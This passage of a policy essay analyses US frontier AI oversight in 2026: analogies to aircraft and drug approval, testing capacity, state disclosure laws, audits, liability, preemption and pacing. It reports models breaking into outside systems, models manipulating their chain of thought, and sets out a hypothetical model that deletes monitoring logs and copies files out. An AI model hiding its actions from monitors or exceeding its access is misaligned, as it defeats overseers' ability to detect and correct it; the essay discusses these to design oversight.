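Congress has moved slowly on this. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

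### How far aircraft and drugs are a guide

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer that wants to sell a new aircraft applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, whether by calculation, ground tests or flight tests. With the certificate, the manufacturer can build copies, but it needs further approval for any major design change. The FAA can later order repairs or ground every aircraft of the type.

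A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to try it in people. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trials can begin. They usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, and can restrict or withdraw the drug if problems appear later.

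Both agencies approve products that change little afterwards. An AI developer can freeze a model's weights, but the product also includes instructions, filters and tools, which the developer may change every week. Customers can also give the model untested abilities by connecting it to new software. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes require a new test. The FRONTIER Act's examples include releasing the weights and letting users fine-tune the model, while OpenAI wants clear thresholds so that most updates can go out without another evaluation.

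The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of a 1960s aircraft and left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power over the aircraft than it had assumed in its original safety analysis. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. AI regulators would have many more software changes to review and would be at least as tempted to rely on the developer's judgement.

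They would also have less time. The seven or eight years Amodei gives for a drug would be far too long for a model, because its successors would overtake it well before the review ended. If the time horizon METR measures for the best models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by about 21% during a 30-day review and 77% during a 90-day one.

The analogies are weakest on what counts as a failure. The FAA expects any fault that would destroy an airliner to happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not confirm this, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without such a fault. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and from how many would have to fail together. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model, because its billions of weights are not parts with known functions.

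Drugs are a closer comparison in this respect, since the FDA sometimes approves medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But a model, unlike a drug, might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. People may also spend months looking for ways to make a released model attack a power station, a risk that approved drugs don't pose.

A new agency could therefore have the FAA's powers as soon as Congress granted them, but it would have to approve or block models on much weaker evidence than the FAA has for aircraft. This is a reason to give the agency powers it can use again after release, when it knows more. The public also shouldn't take a certificate to mean that a model is as safe as an airliner.

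### Whether the testers can keep up

CAISI has $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Scott Alexander guessed that two nonprofit testing groups together spend more than that, at $20 million. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for three years, let CAISI charge fees, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

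Whatever the law requires, a staff shortage can limit how many models the government evaluates. Suppose five developers each release a covered model every two months, which makes 30 evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes one team six weeks. Two teams could finish about 17. Under OpenAI's proposed rule, the other 13 models would go on sale without a completed government evaluation, and a developer might learn to submit models when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI had a veto and no deadline, those 13 would wait in a growing queue. Khan argues that OpenAI's proposed requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with releases.

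Trahan's office argues that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Khan thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and an industry of private assessors would have to start from nothing. Khan seems right about weapons and hacking, although giving testers classified knowledge would require security clearances and interagency agreements that do not yet exist in usable form.

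Private evaluators could still offer a second opinion, provided developers can't hire the most lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best to developers at random. The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but for the gravest risks, inadequate safeguards might become apparent only when a disaster happens.

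### Delays to useful models

A review also delays people who would use the model for good, including defenders. Early access reduces the delay for trusted partners, and OpenAI wants developers to remain free to share models with outside researchers during a review. Small businesses outside these groups would still have to wait.

Deadlines limit the delay that a review can cause, and they can be combined with a veto. Under the FDA's rule for starting human trials, a company may go ahead after 30 days unless the agency has objected. This seems better than a veto with no time limit, and better than OpenAI's version, in which the decision would stay with the developer even if an alarming finding arrived on time.

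If the agency misses its deadline, the default could depend on whether the release is reversible. A developer might be allowed to launch a model on its own servers, since the agency could still order it to switch the model off. That default would be reckless for an open model, so the agency could have a short extension if its early tests had found a specific danger. Developers of open models would complain, fairly, that this puts them at a disadvantage, but the rule differs because no one can recall an open model after a mistake.

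### A veto in the wrong hands

A government with a veto could hold up a model because its developer had criticised the president, or rush the approval of a model from a friendlier company. Anthropic, which has reason to worry because of its own dispute with the Department of War, proposes three kinds of protection. The agency might need a court's approval before imposing a penalty. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. And it would have to apply the same tests to all models of similar ability and give developers a quick appeal if they think it has treated them unfairly.

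The ban on the agency using its own judgement would protect developers well, but it could also prevent the agency from blocking a dangerous model. For example, the agency could not act if intelligence officers learned that a group was about to use a model in an attack but the independent evaluator, who lacked this information, had found nothing wrong. Allowing a temporary block that lapses unless a court upholds it would deal with such cases, and Anthropic includes this among its options for imminent risks.

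Under the Senate draft, the government would block the model and the company could then sue, while under Anthropic's court option, the agency would have to sue first. Losing three months of sales may hurt a company badly even if it eventually wins, so the Senate draft gives officials more opportunity to punish a developer through delay alone.

Even without a veto, the government would still have power over developers through its contracts and emergency powers. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* observes that without a clear statute, governments and developers can both be uncertain about how to manage advanced AI. A narrow veto with published reasons and a right of appeal might expose developers to less arbitrary pressure than they face now, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using contracts and emergency powers to get around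 the veto's limits.

### Rules written by the companies they would govern

When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Khan raises a similar worry about OpenAI's blueprint, whose evaluations and audits could impose a cost on start-ups as they reach the frontier. The size of that cost depends on the threshold and on who pays for the tests, and OpenAI specifies neither.

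Existing thresholds differ in how they treat newcomers. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both require some revenue, so a rich laboratory with none would escape their main duties. Anthropic's framework would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and trained a large enough model. At Alexander's figure of $25 million a year, testing would add at most 2.5% to such a laboratory's costs, which weakens any criticism that the framework is an attempt to burden a future rival. Delay would matter more to the laboratory, since it has no older product to sell in the meantime.

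Both companies have other reasons to favour their own proposals. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, but in 2026 his company wants developers to keep the decision. Amodei has announced that Anthropic will put substantial money behind its proposals. Self-interest alone seems unlikely to explain those proposals, though, because they would let an agency restrict Claude and would assign examiners at random instead of letting the company choose them.

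A legislature can judge each provision separately, whoever wrote it. But Khan warns that it needs enough expertise of its own to do so, or it will end up passing whichever company's draft arrives first.

### Models that nobody releases

Testing before public release sometimes comes too late, because developers use their most capable models themselves before they sell them, and may never sell some of them. The models that found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography in December had not been released, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any customer's help.

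A developer could train a model that excels at AI research and, without releasing it, run thousands of copies for nine months to design a successor. Criminals couldn't buy access, but spies could steal the weights, the model could interfere with the company's monitoring, and the research could outpace everyone's safeguards. A government veto over releases would give the developer more reason to keep the model to itself, since it could avoid an examination by not selling access.

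The 2026 plans deal with internal use mostly through paperwork. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count as deployment. A large developer's framework would still have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but the developer would make that decision itself.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess highly capable models in internal use and how the company monitors them. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. At the recent pace measured by METR, the length of task that the best models can complete more than triples in six months, so a report could be badly out of date before the next one appeared. Anthropic's emergency remedy of restricting "already-deployed models" might cover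 internal use, but only if the law defined deployment more broadly than the FRONTIER Act does.

Aircraft and drug regulation both start well before a product is sold, because people can get hurt during testing. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission before a prototype's first test flight, and a drug company must give the FDA a chance to object before the first volunteer takes the drug. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requiring developers to notify the government before a highly capable model starts real work inside the company, for instance before it first gets permission to change the company's code or use the internet. The government would then have a few weeks to object.

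Deciding which versions of a model require notice would be hard. Researchers try out new versions on their own work every day, and requiring notice of each one would overwhelm the agency with paperwork. Notice would have to depend on a capability threshold, so the developer would still be the first to judge whether its model had reached it. Officials would also learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets, which rivals and foreign governments would want.

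The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a government could afford to do the same with them. Resident inspectors could ask what a model was doing that week without waiting for a launch or a six-monthly report, though the agency would have to rotate them because they might grow too friendly with the developer's staff. Requiring a licence before development would also cover internal models, but the regulator would have to judge each model before it existed, mostly from the compute the developer planned to use.

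## Oversight after release: company pledges, disclosure, audits and liability

Congress has given no agency a standing power to block a frontier model, so most American oversight in December 2026 begins after a developer has decided to release one. It consists of a voluntary pledge, a California disclosure law and the courts. Similar disclosure laws in New York and Illinois will soon take effect.

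### A pledge without a penalty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies the same day to use instead of AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists their companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. All sent their chief executives except OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, signed for it. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of control:

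1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

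Banks have long managed risk in much this way. The main benefit is that bad news reaches people who can act on it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee in direct contact with the safety staff might have heard those warnings. Directors who receive written warnings also find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

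The accord also covers training, so it applies to unreleased models, which most of the federal plans barely address. It took effect immediately, while Congress was still debating.

But *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies should police themselves because outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, a blunter version of Amodei's point about what regulators don't know. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can act against a company for deceiving the public about its own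 practices.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled because the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies still decide how much oversight they get (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai argues that two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain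 from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but readers can check her point against the accord's text. The four layers also don't require a company to publish what its auditor found, so the public may never learn whether a signatory kept its promise.

The pledge is probably most useful inside companies that already want to be careful, because safety staff can cite it to their bosses. It will help least when a company is falling behind its competitors and the auditor has just recommended a delay.

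### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on compute. An amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

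| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties a year later |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus audit results |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if deaths are imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
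| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Protection, with a right to sue | General state labour law | Protection and confidential channels |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

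Two law firms agree that the audit requirement in Illinois's frontier AI law does not apply until 2028, but they disagree about which other duties also start then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the safety framework, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the transparency reports.

Disclosure lets researchers, investors and rival companies compare what developers promise, and it makes a false statement about safety an offence. Khan thinks governments could set up disclosure sooner than any other part of AI regulation, because companies have already written disclosure documents and lawmakers can copy the format.

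The weakness of disclosure is that the developer writes both the framework and the report on it, and decides what to leave out. OpenAI's proposed federal law would permit redactions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and Khan notes that these categories could cover almost anything. She suggests that companies file a complete version with a regulator and that somebody rule on disputed redactions. California and Illinois have gone a little way towards this. California requires large developers to send its emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois.

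A law that punishes a company for breaking its framework, without setting a minimum for what the framework must contain, also encourages companies to write vague promises. A company's lawyers will prefer "We will test our filter as appropriate" to "We will attack our safety filter for 200 hours before every launch," because a prosecutor can check whether the company kept the specific promise but can hardly use the vague one.

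### One incident under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses an unreleased frontier model to write its software. On Monday 6 March 2028, an engineer discovers that the model has been deleting entries from the logs that staff use to monitor it. While the entries were missing, the model copied files to a server outside the company. Nobody has been harmed.

The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". California's definition covers four things:

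- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last could apply here. Deleting the logs looks like deception, but the company might argue that the files were worthless and that the catastrophic risk was no higher than before. The definition is narrow enough that the four break-ins Claude models committed during hacking tests in 2026 probably wouldn't have counted, because they injured nobody and the models had not deceived Anthropic.

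New York and Illinois would probably apply much the same test, since New York has aligned some of its main definitions with California's and Illinois modelled its law on both. The definition of what must be reported is the most important part of the reporting rules. Khan warns that it determines whether officials learn about real events or receive only noise.

If the company decides that the incident counts, it must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 9 March and to California by 21 March. A sensible company would send one report to all three states by Thursday, so the shorter deadline would in practice apply everywhere. Disputes could still arise over when the 72 hours start. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the period starts when the developer identifies a qualifying incident. According to a summary of the Illinois law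 by the software reseller Carahsoft, it starts when the developer learns of one. Under the first wording, a company might take three weeks to decide whether the deleted logs qualify and then claim to have reported on time.

Under either wording, the reporting deadline doesn't start to run until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its four break-ins, and a company that never searched its records would have found nothing and had no duty to report. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to look for incidents, such as a minimum standard for monitoring. Reporting duties also work badly for open models, because a developer can't see what happens on other people's computers.

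None of the three laws lets the office that receives the report switch the model off. Officials can ask questions, warn other agencies and look for patterns across companies. New York's new office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might tighten the reporting requirements as it learns.

Now suppose the managers decide the incident doesn't count and tell the engineer to forget it. The state will then probably hear of it only if she speaks up. California protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing these risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If the company fires the engineer for going to the attorney general, she can sue, ask a court to intervene, and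 recover her lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A colleague in sales who saw the same logs might have no such protection under SB 53. The engineer also has to judge whether the danger is specific and substantial enough to qualify for protection, knowing that her employer's lawyers will say it wasn't. Winter and Bullock propose protecting reports of serious danger even where nobody has broken a law. That would help her only if the law clearly defined serious danger.

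If the concealment were discovered, the three states could fine the company up to $3 million in total for a first violation in each state, or 0.15% of its revenue. A company about to sell shares might easily lose more than that by admitting that its model tampered with its logs. The fines alone seem too small to deter concealment, though a public finding that the company had lied would hurt it more than the fines and would help anyone who later sued.

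### What an independent audit can establish

Illinois's audits could catch some of what a developer fails to report. According to Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

Suppose the company states in its framework that staff review the model's logs every week. The auditor asks for a year of reviews and finds that nine are missing, including those for the two weeks when the model copied the files. The audit is useful because it checks a claim that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust, and because staff are less likely to skip a review if they know an auditor will come.

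But the auditor tested the company only against its own framework. If the framework had promised monthly instead of weekly reviews, the same work by the same staff would have passed easily. The audit can't establish that weekly reviews are enough to catch a model that is good at hiding what it has done, and a developer can get a cleaner report by promising less. The White House accord has the same limitation, because its auditors assess whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

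The auditor needs an outside standard to test the framework. The FRONTIER Act would supply one for very large developers by having licensed verifiers judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This is much harder than counting missing reviews, because without an agreed test for loss of control, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards. An audit against a company's own promises has a definite answer, which is a fair reason to start with one.

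The company also pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false. Illinois's ban on financial interests would presumably stop an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but an auditor without shares still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be rehired next year. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having somebody other than the developer choose them. Desai would have auditors disclose their business relationships before starting and submit their work to outside review. She adds that a firm that helped design the controls shouldn't be trusted to judge them, and that a developer can get a favourable report by narrowing what the auditor examines.

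Qualified auditors are also scarce. Khan says that a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Desai, whose business depends on such a pool, sees progress. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, accountants understand how to test a company's controls, and a new service from an American accountants' institute and the company AIUC combines the two kinds of expertise. It adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to the standard examination of a firm's data security. That should help a business learn whether its customer-service agent leaks data, but it is much less than would be needed to judge whether a developer could stop its model from helping someone grow a pathogen.

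Quarterly tests have an advantage over yearly ones because an auditor who finishes in January has examined arrangements for models much weaker than those the company will be running in December.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to write a standard in advance. If courts make developers pay for the harm they cause, developers have to weigh harm to strangers like any other cost, and they can use everything they know about their own models to decide which precautions to take. This makes liability attractive to people who doubt that officials know enough to regulate AI.

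Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do damage *L*, the safeguard is worth 0.01 × *L* a year to society. A developer that is worth *W* can't lose more than *W*, so to the developer the safeguard is worth only

0.01 × (*L* or *W*, whichever is smaller)

For a developer worth $50 billion, this gives:

| Damage from the accident | Yearly value of the safeguard to society | Yearly value to the developer |
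|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $500 million |

In the first two rows, liability works perfectly. In the last, the developer prepares for a trillion-dollar disaster exactly as it would for a $50 billion one. It would not buy a safeguard that cost $2 billion a year, even though the safeguard would be worth five times that to society.

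Richer companies have more to lose. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, which on paper would cover the damage in the last row. But most of that value would come from expected AI sales. If one of the company's models had just caused a trillion dollars of damage, few people would still want to buy its product, and the company would be worth much less when the victims sued.

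The figures in the table also depend on victims always winning in court. After an epidemic, they would have to trace the virus to a laboratory and then show that the epidemic would not have happened without a particular model. If they succeeded one time in four, the developer would value the safeguard at a quarter of its worth to society, even for a $5 billion accident.

Compulsory insurance could partly fix this problem. If the law made the developer in the example carry $300 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $6 billion a year without the safeguard and $3 billion with it, so the $2 billion safeguard would pay for itself. The insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the developer. But even the $3 billion premium would equal 6% of the company's value every year. One could argue that this is the right result, because a 2% chance of a trillion-dollar loss amounts to $20 billion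 of expected harm a year, and a $50 billion company that imposes it on other people perhaps shouldn't be in business.

The larger difficulty is that insurers could not sell the policy even if they could price it, because the world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in 2024. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. This gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors, and a similar arrangement might work among a handful of frontier developers. Above that limit, though, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what further compensation victims receive.

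Liability for damage caused by AI is also unsettled. The first big test may be a class action against OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer intrusion and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying the models acted on their own. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, but it may also help people who sue. New York's and Illinois's laws expressly prevent private citizens from suing under them, but people can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

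Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to chatbot harms. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of how large the claims will be. They do suggest that liability had become a factor in how investors value AI developers.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would keep developers accountable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard. A court would need to know how careful a developer has to be, who may sue, and whether following the federal rules fully protects a developer from liability or only counts in its favour. The last question is important because, if following the rules gave complete protection, a developer that knew of a danger the rules had missed would have no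 financial reason to deal with it.

For ordinary errors, it may matter less than expected whether the law makes the developer or its business customers pay. Tsoy finds similar results either way, presumably because the fee for using the AI adjusts to reflect who bears the risk. In his model, a legal minimum safety level increases investment, though a strict one lowers profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Neither result covers catastrophes, which his model leaves out.

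Liability works best for harms that are large enough to be worth suing over but small enough for the developer to pay for. It is a poor defence against the catastrophes that safety governance is mainly meant to prevent.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The usual argument for it is that companies can't be expected to follow fifty sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to a "patchwork", but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form, in effect, a national standard, since developers sell their models everywhere.

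The example of the deleted logs supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view. The patchwork required the company to produce only two extra copies of a report. The burden would be much greater if a dozen states each required audits to a different standard, which could easily happen now that Illinois has started. The patchwork also raises a democratic objection, because legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield are in effect writing rules for Texans who never voted for them.

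The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an explanatory document from one sponsor's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft itself doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

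Under OpenAI's own version, which it calls "reverse federalism", states would try out rules first, Congress would adopt the ones they converge on, and the federal law would then replace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep control of matters such as child protection and electricity. Khan expects years of litigation over which risks are "the same" unless Congress defines the phrase precisely.

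Twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to oppose replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and federal minimum requirements that states may exceed, as they can with the federal minimum wage. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the House draft would instead prevent states from going beyond the federal requirements.

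Whether the federal rules would be weaker depends on which rules one compares. The House draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, while the states allow $1 million for a first violation, and its private verifiers would judge whether a framework was adequate, which Illinois's auditors will not do. A supporter of safety governance could reasonably accept three years without new state laws on development in exchange for these provisions. The freeze would still be risky, because AI could change a lot in three years and states could not respond to dangers that Congress had missed. But companies have little reason to support a federal law that only sets a floor, since they would still face state rules on top of it, and refusing to bargain over preemption may mean getting no federal law at all.

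OpenAI's proposal could unintentionally leave a gap in incident reporting. It would require reports of incidents "involving deployed models", but the model that deleted the logs was unreleased. Unless the law counted internal use as deployment, the company would not have to report the incident to Washington, and states could no longer require a report.

Khan's main worry is that Congress could preempt the state laws before the federal tests and assessors exist, which would leave developers answering to neither level of government for a time. The danger isn't immediate, because Trump opposes federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive".

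If Congress acts, it could replace the state laws one duty at a time, ending each state duty on the day its federal counterpart starts working. New York already allows something similar. Its new office may accept federal rules as an alternative way to meet the state's duty to report incidents, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. Incident reporting could move quickly because it needs little more than a definition and an office to receive the reports. The Illinois audits would continue until federal assessors were ready to take over. Companies that wanted to end the state rules would then have a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget.

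## Limits on how fast AI advances

Rules on testing, disclosure and liability apply to one model at a time. A developer could follow all of them and still release a much stronger model every few months, before anyone had learned to monitor the last one. By autumn 2026, some of the people who build these models were asking for limits on how fast AI advances.

### Pacing, pauses and bans

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified capability level.

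A pause stops AI from advancing for a limited time. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A ban has no planned end. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause and also for a ban on superintelligence, and the two need different justifications. Researchers' need for another year can justify a pause. A permanent ban makes sense only if no amount of research would make superintelligence acceptable, or if nobody could be trusted to control it. A ban would also require a legal definition of superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

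Such a definition could set a fixed ceiling on compute. The essay Keep the Future Human gives the example of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. But a fixed ceiling permits more and more capable models as training methods improve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A training ceiling of 10^27 would have stopped none of those. Some may also fall below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, depending on which computations count toward it.

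A limit on data centres restricts the supply of compute but leaves developers free to use existing chips as they like. Pacing restricts what developers do with their chips, so companies can keep building data centres and use them to serve customers. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Sam Altman said in September that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Under IFP's version of pacing, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Only a company that crossed that threshold would face incentives to move resources towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

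### What the extra time is for

If one country builds a series of ten models in 18 months and another builds the same ten in 36 months, the second might be safer because people have more time to learn how each model behaves and to build protections against the next.

Developers now monitor models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) warns that the company can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. If a replacement for this monitoring takes 14 months to develop, three new generations of models will arrive before it at a pace of one every four months, but only one will at half that pace.

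Dario Amodei made a similar case for pacing, also in September. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he thinks slower capability gains could give safety researchers an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). He argues that they would use the time well because they can get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones.

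Researchers don't always learn more by waiting. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually come together with progress in AI generally. For example, nobody could monitor a chain of thought until models reasoned in words. A laboratory that stopped all development might run out of useful things to study, which is a reason to prefer a slower pace to a long halt.

### Why a cap on speed might beat a tax

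Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which kind of rule works best when a company knows more than its regulator. They assume the following:

- The technology is either good or bad, and the company and the regulator start with the same estimate of which. Society gains from scaling up a good technology and loses from scaling up a bad one.
- The company can never scale the technology back down.
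- Both sides learn as the technology grows and also as time passes, since some side effects take time to appear. The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company is keener to gamble than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator could choose a fixed cap, a tax, or some more elaborate rule. She doesn't know what the company has learned or how skewed its motives are, so she looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across those possibilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. It sets a maximum level for each period, which the regulator revises as she learns more, and the company pays nothing as long as it stays below that level. The right maximum is the level she would choose if she ran the company herself with only her own information.

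No rule can guarantee more than that, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit achieves it because a company goes slower than the limit only when it has learned something that would make society slow down too. For example, suppose scaling up is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad. The company escapes most of the harm, so for it the values are 10 and −2. Leaving aside the value of waiting for more information, society should stop when the chance that the technology is bad passes 50%. The company stops only when that chance passes 83%, by which point society would already want to stop.

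A second theorem, which assumes a finite number of technology levels, shows that the adaptive limit is the only one of these best rules that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This is useful because a company that expects the regulator to abandon a limit will prepare to break it. The results also hold if a bad technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research, as long as a larger scale doesn't make this easier.

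The theorems support a particular kind of rule, but they don't determine how strict it should be. The regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger and a value for the gains and losses, the same guesses Jones's models of growth and extinction depend on. She must also be able to measure how far the technology has advanced. And the model has only one company, so nobody can overtake it while it waits.

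### Four options for the United States

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to pace its own developers:

1. Pause improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
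3. Impose a lag on the models used for AI research. A model might be allowed to help with such research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month.

The government would normally start with the pause, which needs almost no preparation, then move to the second or third option, and adopt the risk cap once competent assessors existed. AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which it judges by whether companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. The group's members disagreed about whether to start strict pacing immediately, but all wanted the government to try a moderate version.

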